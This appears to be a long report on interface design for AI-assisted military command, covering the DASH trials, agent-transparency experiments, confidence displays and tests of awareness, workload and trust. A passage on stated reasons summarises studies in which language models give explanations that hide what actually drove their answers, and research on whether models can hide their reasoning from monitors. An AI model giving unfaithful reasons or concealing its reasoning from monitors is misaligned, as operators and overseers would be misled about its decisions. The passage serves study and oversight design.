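Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that the trouble with automation was poor feedback rather than automation itself. One of his examples was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in an outer engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it could do no more, and the aircraft then rolled and fell some 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control. A human co-pilot would probably have mentioned having to steer increasingly hard to one side. Norman thought the autopilot could have kept flying the aircraft if it had given the crew similar information.

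Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested a display of that kind in a driving simulator in 2007. Some drivers using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, had a graphic that continuously showed the distance and closing speed the system was using. When a situation needed harder braking than the system could provide, these drivers braked faster and more consistently than those without the graphic, and had no collisions. They kept the benefit of the automation and still noticed when it reached its limits. But they had only one car ahead to monitor. A battle manager who had to watch a graphic for each of forty tracks would lose much of the workload reduction the automation had provided.

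The trade-off itself may not hold in skilled work. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the control of industrial processes, doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. In a 2020 paper, they reported that an experiment with licensed operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear control room did not show the predicted trade-offs. Such simulations use few crews, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of awareness, but its operators resembled experienced command staff more closely than students playing a game do.

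Kaber himself came to worry that results varied too much between experiments for levels of automation to guide designers. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could address some of these concerns. The model still seems a sensible warning for designers of new systems, but it can't predict how much awareness a particular headquarters will lose.

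The Swedish test of an adaptive filter is further evidence against a fixed trade-off, since the filter improved awareness when people were busy.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run some of the most publicised recent trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies spend two weeks in Las Vegas building software alongside the air battle managers who test it. In the first experiment, which ExecutiveGov (2025) reported in June 2025, crews worked first without the tools and then with them.

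In July 2025 six companies and a team of Air Force developers built tools to rank the weapons available against a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and was about as accurate. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. An operator who spent five seconds reviewing each solution would need 25 minutes for a single problem. In practice the operator has to trust the ranking and look only at the top few solutions.

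In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), one airman said the process took about ten minutes by hand and that the reasons some tools gave for their rankings made battle managers more confident. Another participant said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the work, said the software made recommendations 16 times faster. One-sixteenth of ten minutes is nearly 40 seconds, not under ten seconds, so the published figures probably measure different things.

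The third experiment, in September 2025, dealt with whole courses of action, such as how to move aircraft from a damaged base or protect a drifting warship. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with seven development teams. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public-affairs release, that the software generated courses of action in less than a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. With the best tool, 97% of the options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the options people produced.

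That comparison is between the best of seven tools and people in general. The release omits the other six tools' scores, the number of operators, the number of options, and who judged validity and by what rules. Ohlund gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and one stressful hour to solve them. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and reworked the written briefing so that its software could use them. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

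The same interview contains a fairly good argument for the software. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained everything. Software that looks up a missile's range when an operator needs it should reduce the load on memory, and may leave the operator more attention for where the aircraft is going.

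But the 97% and 48% compare software alone with people alone, so they don't measure how well an operator performs with the tool. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. Operators still had to finish them. The Air Force hasn't published how long that took, or whether people who began with the machine's draft understood the plan as well as those who wrote one from scratch.

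The Department of War says that the 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, gathered workload data in July 2025. A caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes the wing's experts analysing more of this data at another DASH a year later. Henley's article of the same title quotes Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for DASH, who says a well-designed human-machine team "can effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources". None of these releases gives a score for workload or situational awareness, so outsiders can't check the claim.

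### Eye tracking and offline language models

The crews in the first two DASH experiments worked without the tools first, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. A university experiment shows how large the effect of practice can be. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 students, most with military training, protected a convoy with the help of three drones while an eye tracker followed where they looked on the main map. If they hadn't noticed an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the software showed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink.

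Each student did one run with this aid and one without, in varied order. The score combined the convoy's remaining health (50%), the time taken (35%) and the reporting of late strikes (15%). Students scored significantly higher with the aid overall (p = 0.013), but the gain appeared only among those who did the unaided run first. Those who used the aid first scored about the same on both runs (p = 0.770).

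Practice can explain this pattern even if the aid also helped. Suppose the aid adds A points and the practice from one run adds P. Students who used the aid in their second run would score A + P more with it than without it, while students who used it in their first run would score only A − P more. If A and P are about equal, the first difference is large and the second is close to zero, which is what the researchers found. The aid would then have helped about as much as one practice run. This assumes that students learn as much from a run with the aid as from one without it, and Jei and colleagues want to check this by testing separate groups. The DASH crews all did their first run without the aid, so nobody can separate its effect from that of practice in their results.

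There is less evidence on workload and awareness. The students didn't fill in a questionnaire on either, and their pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, was about the same in both runs. The aid didn't speed up their first decision after an interruption by a statistically significant amount. In interviews, 88% said they hadn't noticed the cues. That suggests the aid didn't annoy them, but it's hard to tell whether they understood the situation better or just looked at the right box more often.

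Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) measured analysts' workload, but only for work done without the language-model assistant they had built. The assistant searches military manuals and cites the passages behind its answers. It works without an internet connection so that analysts can use it on secure sites. Four Brazilian Air Force image analysts and the assistant took the same ten-question test on one manual. The analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated that work on the NASA-TLX scales, giving it 6.0 out of 7 for mental demand and 4.2 overall.

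Dantas and colleagues infer that the assistant could reduce this load, but none of the analysts used it. The assistant scored 8 out of 10, which they say matched the human score, but it matched only the lowest-scoring analyst. The other three answered every question correctly. The assistant took 7.1 minutes when it answered with a single letter and 20.3 minutes when it had to justify its answers, as it would for an analyst who wanted to check them. The analysts averaged 26.5 minutes on their own, so an analyst would have about 37 seconds per question to check a justification before the time saving was gone. The test ran on a laptop, and faster hardware would leave more time, but the analyst would still have to check the answers.

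### The work that assistance adds

In a British prototype headquarters, machine assistance removed one kind of work and added another. Between 2021 and 2024 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded a "human-agent collective", in which planners and software agents plan a campaign together. *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, 2024) describes trials in which two former military planners replanned the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily. One agent identified groups with a stake in an issue and summarised their interests. Another proposed "decisive conditions", the changes a force must bring about on the way to its goal.

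The first agent saved the planners from searching documents and named groups they hadn't thought of. The planners used the time to discuss how those groups might react, which is the third level of situational awareness. The second agent saved them some drafting, but because of a gap in its data, it didn't generate conditions the way planners do. Some of its proposals looked weak or irrelevant, and the planners spent extra time working out where the proposals had come from and which were worth using. They still found some of the ideas new and useful.

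Turner and colleagues rate this as a low level of evidence. The two planners belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario, and people performed some of the software's functions behind the scenes. The researchers relied on observation and discussion and did not use a workload scale. But the account is more informative about everyday use than the DASH releases, because it describes what the planners did after they received the output.

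Before getting any output, a planner must choose the issue and phrase the request, or decide whether to accept an issue that the software suggests. The first British agent then took 10 to 15 minutes to reply, so the planners went back to their own discussion and had to interrupt it when the answer came. Faster models shorten the wait, but the planner still has to know what to ask.

Several agents also have to work together. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools from different developers, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). One identified objects of interest, another matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and the last generated courses of action. If each tool were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. An operator who doubts the final plan has to find out which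 tool went wrong. The Air Force's linking software passes data from one tool to the next, and it can pass errors along too. When two agents work side by side and disagree, the operator has to choose between them and may know too little about either to do so.

Captain Adam Sochia, who took part in the May experiment, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking, and that with the software they completed five or six in the same time. That is roughly ten minutes per tasking, but the team was still busy the whole time and had five or six situations to follow instead of one. Their workload could have increased, and they could have missed more details.

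Performance can also stay level while workload rises. In a Belgian experiment, *Cognitive Load and Automation in Armoured Vehicle Simulation* (2024), 11 people detected and engaged targets with a highly automated gun turret. In some scenarios they also had to compare each sound they heard with one from a few steps earlier. This extra task raised their workload, as measured by their own ratings and their pupils, but didn't significantly change how well they handled the turret. The researchers attribute the steady performance to the automation. They may be right, but their abstract mentions no comparison with a manual turret, so the turret task may just have been easy enough to leave attention to spare.

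Commanders largely decide whether faster software reduces operators' workload. The British planners used the time they saved to think through what other groups might do. Sochia's team could do the same if it still had one tasking an hour, but not if its headquarters expected six.

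## Does showing the machine's reasoning lead to better-placed trust?

An operator with ten minutes for each tasking, as in Sochia's team, can't redo the software's work but may have time to check its reasons. Designers call an interface transparent if it shows what the machine is doing, why, and how uncertain its output is. They hope this will help operators judge when to trust the machine, but it could also lead operators to accept more of its recommendations, whether right or wrong.

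In experiments with simulated unmanned vehicles, people were usually better at judging advice when they could see the reasons for it. But the researchers had made sure that the reasons were true, and most participants had time to read them. A language model may give false reasons, and operators in a busy headquarters may not have time to read them.

### One recommendation at each level

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the model behind most of these experiments, usually shortened to SAT. The model applies Endsley's three levels of situational awareness to the software agent instead of the battlefield. Slides published by the National Academies phrase the levels as questions: what the agent is trying to achieve, why, and what the operator should expect to happen. Uncertainty belongs to the last level, although later experiments often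 tested it separately.

In the following invented example, a radar on a naval base has picked up an unidentified boat near the fuel pier. A planning agent recommends sending a drone (Plan A) and offers an unmanned boat as the alternative (Plan B).

| Level | What the display adds |
|---|---|
| 1: what | Plan A sends Drone 3 from the north pad to the pier. Plan B sends Boat 1. |
| 2: why | Arrival time counts most and camera coverage second. Drone 3 is faster, and its direct route avoids the no-fly zone. |
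| 3: what to expect | Drone 3 arrives in 4 minutes and can stay for 20. Boat 1 arrives in 9 minutes and can stay for three hours. |
| 3, with uncertainty | The wind at the pier is unknown. The agent has assumed that it is calm. |

Each line helps the operator catch a different mistake. If the commander wants the boat watched for two hours, the reasons show that the agent gave endurance little weight, and the forecast shows that Drone 3 would have to leave after 20 minutes. If a gale warning has just come in, the uncertainty line shows that the agent hasn't used it. But no line would reveal that the radar had mistaken a buoy for a boat, because the agent's reasoning starts from the track it was given.

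Designers can show an agent's reasoning without much text. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes a display that compared two plans on scales for time, coverage, fuel endurance and general capability. Each plan's circle moved up a scale as the plan got better, wider columns marked the factors that the agent weighted more heavily, and a hollow circle meant that the agent was unsure. Larger vehicle icons on the map represented faster vehicles, but a newcomer could easily think they represented larger ones.

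### The unmanned-vehicle experiments

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test. Participants directed air, ground and sea vehicles defending a base. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant did eight missions with basic plan information, eight with reasons added, and eight with forecasts and uncertainty as well. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent lacked information that participants had, such as an intelligence report or a change in the commander's intent.

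*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) reports that people accepted wrong advice less often and rejected right advice less often with the two fuller displays. Neither workload nor response time increased.

Cha and colleagues report that performance improved when the display gave reasons but barely changed when it added forecasts and uncertainty. This last addition did raise participants' trust, but more trust is not clearly a benefit if decisions don't improve. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) summarize the same experiment more favorably in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, reporting that both performance and calibration were best with the fullest display.

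Stowers and colleagues ran a follow-up that separated uncertainty from forecasts. Participants did best when the display included uncertainty. Barnes and colleagues say the improvement was clearest in correct rejections, and correct acceptances followed the same trend. Workload again stayed level, but this time participants took significantly longer to decide, presumably because they were reading more.

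The display in the follow-up marked uncertain forecasts and showed in yellow text what information the agent lacked, such as the condition of a road, and what it had assumed instead. Cha and colleagues think this kind of explanation was useful even without a number. It shows an operator which fact to look up, which "70% confident" doesn't. The team had also redesigned the rest of the display since the first experiment, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

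Both experiments used university participants and an agent that was wrong 37.5% of the time. Someone who sees that many errors has good reason to keep checking, and these experiments don't show whether people would still read the agent's reasons after weeks of correct advice. The errors were also easier to catch because participants always had the missing fact on the screen. An operator who has only the fused track can't correct a fusion error this way.

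### When more detail makes things worse

The US Army's RoboLeader experiments tested the effect of showing an agent's reasons to people who were busy with several tasks. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while watching for threats, and the agent sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third saw the recommendation, the reason and how old the information was, such as "1 hour".

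In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that those who saw the agent's reasoning chose routes better and were less complacent, without feeling a higher workload. When the display also showed the age of the information, participants behaved much like those who had received no reasoning. The age was hard to interpret, since fog reported an hour ago might have cleared or thickened. The two groups that chose worse routes also reported more trust in the agent.

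In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes. This time the agent's reasons didn't clearly help anyone, and they seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Perhaps people who could already compare the routes had little use for the reasons, while those inclined to defer to the agent used them as an excuse to stop comparing.

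A third Army project used a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants monitored the robot and had no recommendations to accept or reject, so the project tested their understanding. In one experiment, they understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better when its display included forecasts, and workload didn't differ between displays. Marking the uncertain information didn't improve the results further. Cha and colleagues' explanation is that a planner choosing between two routes has time to look into a doubtful assumption, while a soldier who may come under fire needs to read the robot's status at a glance.

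*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five of the early studies for Australia's defence science organisation, DST Group. It concluded that showing the agent's reasons generally improved performance, but that further detail sometimes reduced it. Results for trust and ease of use conflicted. DST Group then planned its own programme with Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia and other partners. The aim, set out in DST Group's *Adapting the Transparency of Autonomous Systems to Optimise Human-Autonomy Teaming*, was to find how much information to show in command settings, and in what form.

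A 2023 experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft comes closest to answering this question. Participants chose unmanned vehicles for missions using advice that was sometimes wrong. When this was their only task, a more transparent display helped them tell good advice from bad. When they had other tasks as well, it made them trust the advice more, decide faster and lean towards agreeing with it. Correct acceptance and correct rejection no longer improved together, because leaning towards agreement means accepting more bad advice as well as more good advice. The busy participants may have taken the detailed reasons as a sign of quality without working through them.

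### Explanations that persuade

Studies of civilian tasks have found the same problem. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Its advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

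Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that whether explanations lead to better-placed trust depends on how much effort they save. In their experiments, people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people reasonably skip the check.

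This also explains much of the military evidence. An explanation such as "Dense Fog ahead" can be checked quickly against a weather report. A paragraph about why a vehicle's movements resemble those of a missile launcher may take longer to check than the drone footage itself. Length alone can also persuade people, as it did the readers in Steyvers's experiments.

In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations also made the Israeli soldiers less averse to the targeting system, but that was an improvement only if their aversion fell more for correct recommendations than for wrong ones.

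### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In the unmanned-vehicle experiments, the displayed reasons were the actual basis for the recommendation. Designers can guarantee this for a conventional planner by displaying the weights it used to rank the plans. A language model generates its reasons as additional text, which may not describe the computation that produced its answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. Their written explanations gave plausible arguments for these answers and didn't mention the pattern.

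Models that write out long reasoning before answering disclose more of what influenced their answers, but not reliably. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a model had evidently used the hint, its written reasoning mentioned it in about 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are several generations old, so the percentages may be different for the models in use in 2026. A headquarters would need to measure this for its own model, and again whenever a supplier replaced it.

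Suppose a model labels an aircraft hostile and cites its speed and its heading towards the port. The officer checks both, finds them correct and accepts the label. But the model chose that label because an earlier message had called the aircraft "probably hostile". The officer now believes that the sensor data and the message support each other, although the model's label mostly repeats the message. The Patriot crew faced a similar problem when the lack of a friend-or-foe reply seemed to confirm a label that already depended on the missing reply.

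Engineers can test whether the remark affected the label by removing it and running the model again several times, since its answers vary. If the label usually changes, the remark mattered. The test takes computing time instead of the officer's attention, but either someone has to suspect the remark first or the software has to remove each input in turn.

There are reasonable grounds for giving written reasoning some weight. A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task was hard enough for a model to need its written steps, the model struggled to hide what it was doing from a monitor. So written steps may be fairly informative for a complicated plan and much less so for a quick label. Tomek Korbak and many co-authors, also in 2025, called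 monitoring written reasoning a promising but fragile opportunity, partly because future training could make the written steps less revealing.

Even truthful reasoning takes time to read. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine technician who must monitor weapons systems and also review an AI's reasoning about alerts from nearly a thousand computers. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word trace takes four minutes to read. At that speed, an officer with 14 seconds per strike, the time implied by Sankar's account of Maven, could read about 58 words.

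The same paper cites a long-term study, published in 2025, of analysts in a working cyber-security centre. The analysts used language models mostly to make sense of alerts and gather context, not to reach final decisions. The study recommended that software show them evidence instead of recommendations. That would avoid invented reasons, though the model would still select which evidence to show.

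### Other ways to prompt a check

Designers can also give operators something quicker to check than an explanation, or change the order and pace of the decision. The main options have different drawbacks.

| Remedy | How it should help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence for each case | Directs attention to doubtful advice | Engineers must keep testing that the figures are right |
| Access to raw sensor data | Lets the operator find errors made earlier in the chain | Time and expertise |
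| Count of hidden items | Reminds the operator that the picture is incomplete | A little screen space |
| Operator judges first | Keeps the machine's answer from shaping the operator's | A few seconds for every case |
| Deliberate delay | Leaves time to think or for new data to arrive | The opportunity to act |

Showing the machine's **confidence** has the best evidence behind it in tasks like these. In a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, instructor pilots flew a simulator through icing conditions with a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. Pilots who could see the aid's confidence change stalled less often and were more willing to reverse an action that wasn't working. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Tove Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly, but also slowed them down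 and raised their workload.

The form of the display may explain part of that drawback. Cha and colleagues point out that people handle probabilities near 0% or 100% badly. The difference between 95% and 99% looks small, but the odds of being right rise from 19:1 to 99:1. If shooting wrongly would be 50 times as bad as wrongly holding fire, an operator should fire at 99% but not at 95%. Displaying these figures as "wrong 1 time in 20" and "wrong 1 time in 100" would make the difference easier to see.

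Pictures can be even quicker to understand. In a 2002 study by Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz, people had to decide whether a blurred icon was hostile or friendly, and those who saw only the blurred icon did better than those who also saw a probability. Blurring can work under severe time pressure because it requires no reading. It serves the same purpose as an avatar that shows uncertainty through its behavior, but it is a poor choice when the operator needs to tell 95% from 99%.

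All of this assumes that the confidence figures are accurate. If a classifier marks 200 labels as 90% certain and only 150 are right, the true figure is 75%, and the display has made operators overconfident. A decoy built to look like a tank may also get a very high score. Even accurate figures may not improve decisions. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that showing an AI's confidence helped people calibrate their trust in it but did not make their joint decisions with the AI more accurate, probably because the people knew little that the AI didn't.

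**Raw sensor data** can supply that independent knowledge. It is the only remedy here that would let an operator discover that the "boat" at the pier was a buoy. But operators who have the data may not use it, as Skitka's students showed with their instruments. Opening drone footage takes a trained analyst perhaps a minute, so under time pressure this remedy works only for a few selected cases. A small image beside the recommendation would be quicker to check than a link to the full recording.

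**A count of hidden items** takes almost no time to read, but an operator can't tell from "153 tracks hidden" which one matters. A breakdown would be more useful. If the display showed that the filter had hidden 140 aircraft on civil airways, 11 slow ones and 2 with conflicting sensor reports, the operator would know to look at those 2 first. The evidence that a count helps is indirect, and an operator who sees the same number every day will probably stop noticing it.

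Operators who judge a case before seeing the machine's answer can investigate any disagreement. Suppose both must choose between hostile and friendly, the machine is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases, which will contain 8 of every 10 machine errors. When they agree, they will be right about 97% of the time. The operator can therefore use any spare time to check the disagreements, where it will do the most good. The advantage shrinks if both work from the same faulty track.

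Experiments only partly support making people think before they accept an AI's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. Participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or ask for it. Taken together, these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. People liked the most effective versions least. The 199 participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so the results may not carry over to air defence.

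In a smaller 2022 study, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays, with some recording a provisional opinion before they saw the AI's. Those who did so agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They had become more committed to their own view, which is not the same as judging the advice better. A sensible procedure would therefore send serious disagreements to a second person automatically. Recording an opinion first didn't slow the radiologists down overall.

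In a command system, a first judgement might take ten seconds. US forces struck roughly 340 targets a day in the Iran campaign, and first judgements on that many would take less than an hour a day. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, each hour's recommendations would need nearly three hours of first judgements, which is impossible without more staff. The method can work under moderate time pressure if the operator makes a one-key choice while the software is processing the track.

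Requiring technicians to check only a sample of alerts would take less work. Conklin and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a system that keeps every alert the AI has handled alone and regularly makes the technician review some of them. They cite a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. Reviewing 2% of those at two minutes each would take a team three hours a day. If the AI had wrongly dismissed one alert in 1,000, the sample would contain a mistake on only about one day in 12, so random review is a weak way to catch individual errors. Supervisors could add test cases with known errors, as airports do when they project fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, provided the system reveals each test before anyone acts on it.

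**Deliberate delay** is the least suited to time pressure. The wait in Buçinca's experiment was 30 seconds, while the officer in Sankar's example would have 15 seconds for a whole strike. Even for a longer decision, waiting helps only if the operator uses the time or the situation becomes clearer. Waiting would probably have brought new evidence about the Tornado over Kuwait, but it helps little before a strike on a building if nobody looks at the building again.

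Delay is much easier to justify for a planned strike on a fixed target, where waiting an hour may do no harm. Software could also impose a delay only in some cases, such as when its confidence is low or many civilians are nearby. If 10% of 1,000 recommendations triggered a one-minute pause, that would add 100 minutes of waiting. Air-defence crews would need a way to override the pause, and commanders would need to review how often they used it, because the pause has no effect if crews always override it.

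## How should such an interface be tested, and what do the rules require?

Commanders have to record what crews do to learn whether they use a pause to think or simply override it. Every other design choice discussed so far has to be tested the same way. A headquarters can use several standard instruments to test whether an avatar, a three-dimensional view or a filter helps its operators, but each measures something narrower than its name suggests.

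### What operators know about the situation

The best-known test of situational awareness is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions whose answers the simulator has recorded. An air-defence operator might be asked to mark the unidentified aircraft on an empty map, name the one that has left its airway, and pick out those that will be within missile range in five minutes. These questions test perception, understanding and anticipation.

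SAGAT measures what operators hold in memory. Someone who leaves altitudes on the screen and looks them up when needed may score badly while working well. Operators also learn from the questions what the experimenter cares about, so a good score at the fifth stop may partly reflect preparation for the test. If the questions are too hard, as in the Coventry voice experiment, the scores don't distinguish one display from another. A live headquarters can't use the method because it can't pause real aircraft to ask the questions.

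SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, measures an operator's awareness without freezing the simulation. Francis Durso and colleagues developed it in the 1990s with air traffic controllers. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting. The operator accepts it when there is time and then answers with the screens still on. The delay before accepting indicates workload, and the delay between accepting and answering indicates awareness, on the theory that someone who understands the situation either knows the answer or knows where to look.

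Busy operators put off SPAM's question, which weakens the test. If an operator accepts it only after a 40-second crisis, the answer reveals little about what the operator knew during the crisis. The question is also an extra task, and it can remind the operator of a forgotten aircraft. Displays that make facts quick to find do well on SPAM, so the chat window for underwater vehicles would probably do well whether or not its users understood the mission.

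Endsley compared the two methods in a 2021 review of 243 studies. SAGAT detected a difference between conditions in 94% of cases and SPAM in 64%, and the two predicted performance about equally well. The 94% is probably too high, because Endsley invented SAGAT and studies that find no difference are less likely to be published. Still, nobody has shown that freezing the simulation, as SAGAT does, harms performance much, so SAGAT looks like the better default for simulator trials.

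With SART, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, operators rate themselves. R. M. Taylor published it in 1990 for use with aircrew. In its longer form, people score ten items from 1 to 7, and the researcher combines them into three totals:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation required, and supply is how much the operator had to give. Suppose an operator rates understanding at 15 and supply at 18 with each of two displays, but rates demand at 10 with the first and 16 with the second. Adding understanding and supply and subtracting demand gives scores of 23 and 17, although the operator reported the same understanding of both situations. SART is cheap and works after a live exercise, but people can't report what they don't know they missed. An operator whose filter has hidden an attacker may honestly give the highest rating for understanding,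 so SART is a poor choice for testing filters.

### How hard operators are working

NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also choose, from each of the 15 pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to their workload, which gives each scale a weight. Many researchers skip this step and average the ratings equally.

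The choice of version can change the score considerably. Suppose a console operator gives ratings out of 100 of 80 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 90 for time pressure, 30 for poor performance, 70 for effort and 50 for frustration. The plain average is 55. If the operator also picked time pressure in five pairs, mental demand in four, effort in three, performance in two and frustration in one, the weighted score is 73. Scores from studies that used different versions are therefore not comparable. A more basic problem is that people fill in the form afterwards, when they may not clearly remember two minutes of overload during half an hour of routine work.

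The Detection Response Task, the buzzer test from the second avatar trial, can show such peaks. A 2016 international standard for driver research specifies a signal every three to five seconds, or about 15 readings a minute. Slow or missing responses mean that the person had little attention to spare. But the buzzer adds work, and people decide for themselves how seriously to take it. A crew that ignores the buzzer to concentrate on a missile will look overloaded, while a crew that answers every buzz may be neglecting the missile. Researchers therefore have to report performance on both tasks.

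Eye trackers record where the eyes point and how wide the pupils are. Gaze data are good evidence that an operator did not inspect something, at least if it was too small to read from the corner of the eye. Gaze is weak evidence that an operator took something in, since the busy students at Université Laval looked at changed aircraft without registering the change. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond strongly to light. A bright three-dimensional landscape would make them smaller than a dark map would, which a researcher could mistake for lower workload.

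### Why trust has to show in behaviour

Most studies of trust in automation use a 12-item questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. People rate each statement on a seven-point scale. The first five statements express suspicion, starting with the statement that the system is deceptive, and the other seven are favourable, such as that the system is reliable. In 2019 Robert Gutzwiller and colleagues raised the concern that this order biases the answers. The wording also complicates comparisons between interfaces. Asking whether a system is deceptive makes much more sense for an avatar than for a filter, so the two could receive different scores for reasons that have little to do with trust.

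Newer scales fix some of these problems. Heather Wojton and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supports the Pentagon's testers, published TOAST in 2020. Its nine items cover whether people understand the system and whether it performs well, but not its intentions. In 2025 Melanie McGrath and colleagues validated a three-item version of the Jian scale, short enough to repeat several times during a task.

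A questionnaire cannot establish that trust is calibrated, because calibration depends on whether the operator accepts the machine's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. A record of correct decisions isn't enough either. Suppose a machine chooses between "hostile" and "friendly" and is right 90% of the time. With only two options, an operator who rejects a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. Operator A accepts 95% of the machine's right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, while Operator B accepts 90% of the right advice and 5% of the wrong advice. Both operators decide correctly 90.5% of the time, even though A accepts far more of the wrong advice.

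| In 1,000 cases | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 905 (90.5%) | 905 (90.5%) |
| Correct decisions if only 70% of the advice is right | 815 | 915 |

A and B have the same score, only slightly better than the machine's own 90%, but A lets through ten times as many machine errors as B. The last row shows what happens if both keep their habits when jamming or bad weather makes the advice worse. A's accuracy drops by nine percentage points, while B's rises by one. They also differ on the d′ score that Carter and colleagues used for their periscope task, with 1.6 for A and 2.9 for B. B isn't better in every job, though. If rejecting sound advice means letting a missile through, B's 90 such rejections might be the greater danger.

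Agreement also overstates reliance, because an operator may reach the same answer alone. Someone who is right 80% of the time without help, and whose errors are unrelated to the machine's, would match 80% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice without reading it. So only about 30 points of A's 50% can count as following the machine. Researchers can estimate this baseline by giving a comparable group the same cases without advice. Asking each operator to decide first is simpler, but it changes how people treat the advice, as the veterinary radiologists showed.

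### Planting errors

If software is right 99% of the time and each operator works through 100 cases in a trial, about 37% of operators will see no errors, and most of the rest will see only one or two. To test how operators respond when the software is wrong, the organisers have to plant errors at known points.

Testers can't plant too many errors, or operators will stay on their guard, as they may have done in the unmanned-vehicle experiments. People look less carefully for things that rarely occur. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A trial with frequent errors will therefore overstate how well operators catch rare ones. Testers can avoid this by giving each operator few errors and recruiting more operators, which is expensive.

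The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. For each error, the organisers should write down beforehand what evidence would have revealed it and whether the operator could reach that evidence in time. If nothing on the console shows that two aircraft have been fused into one, missing the second aircraft is a failure of the console, not the operator.

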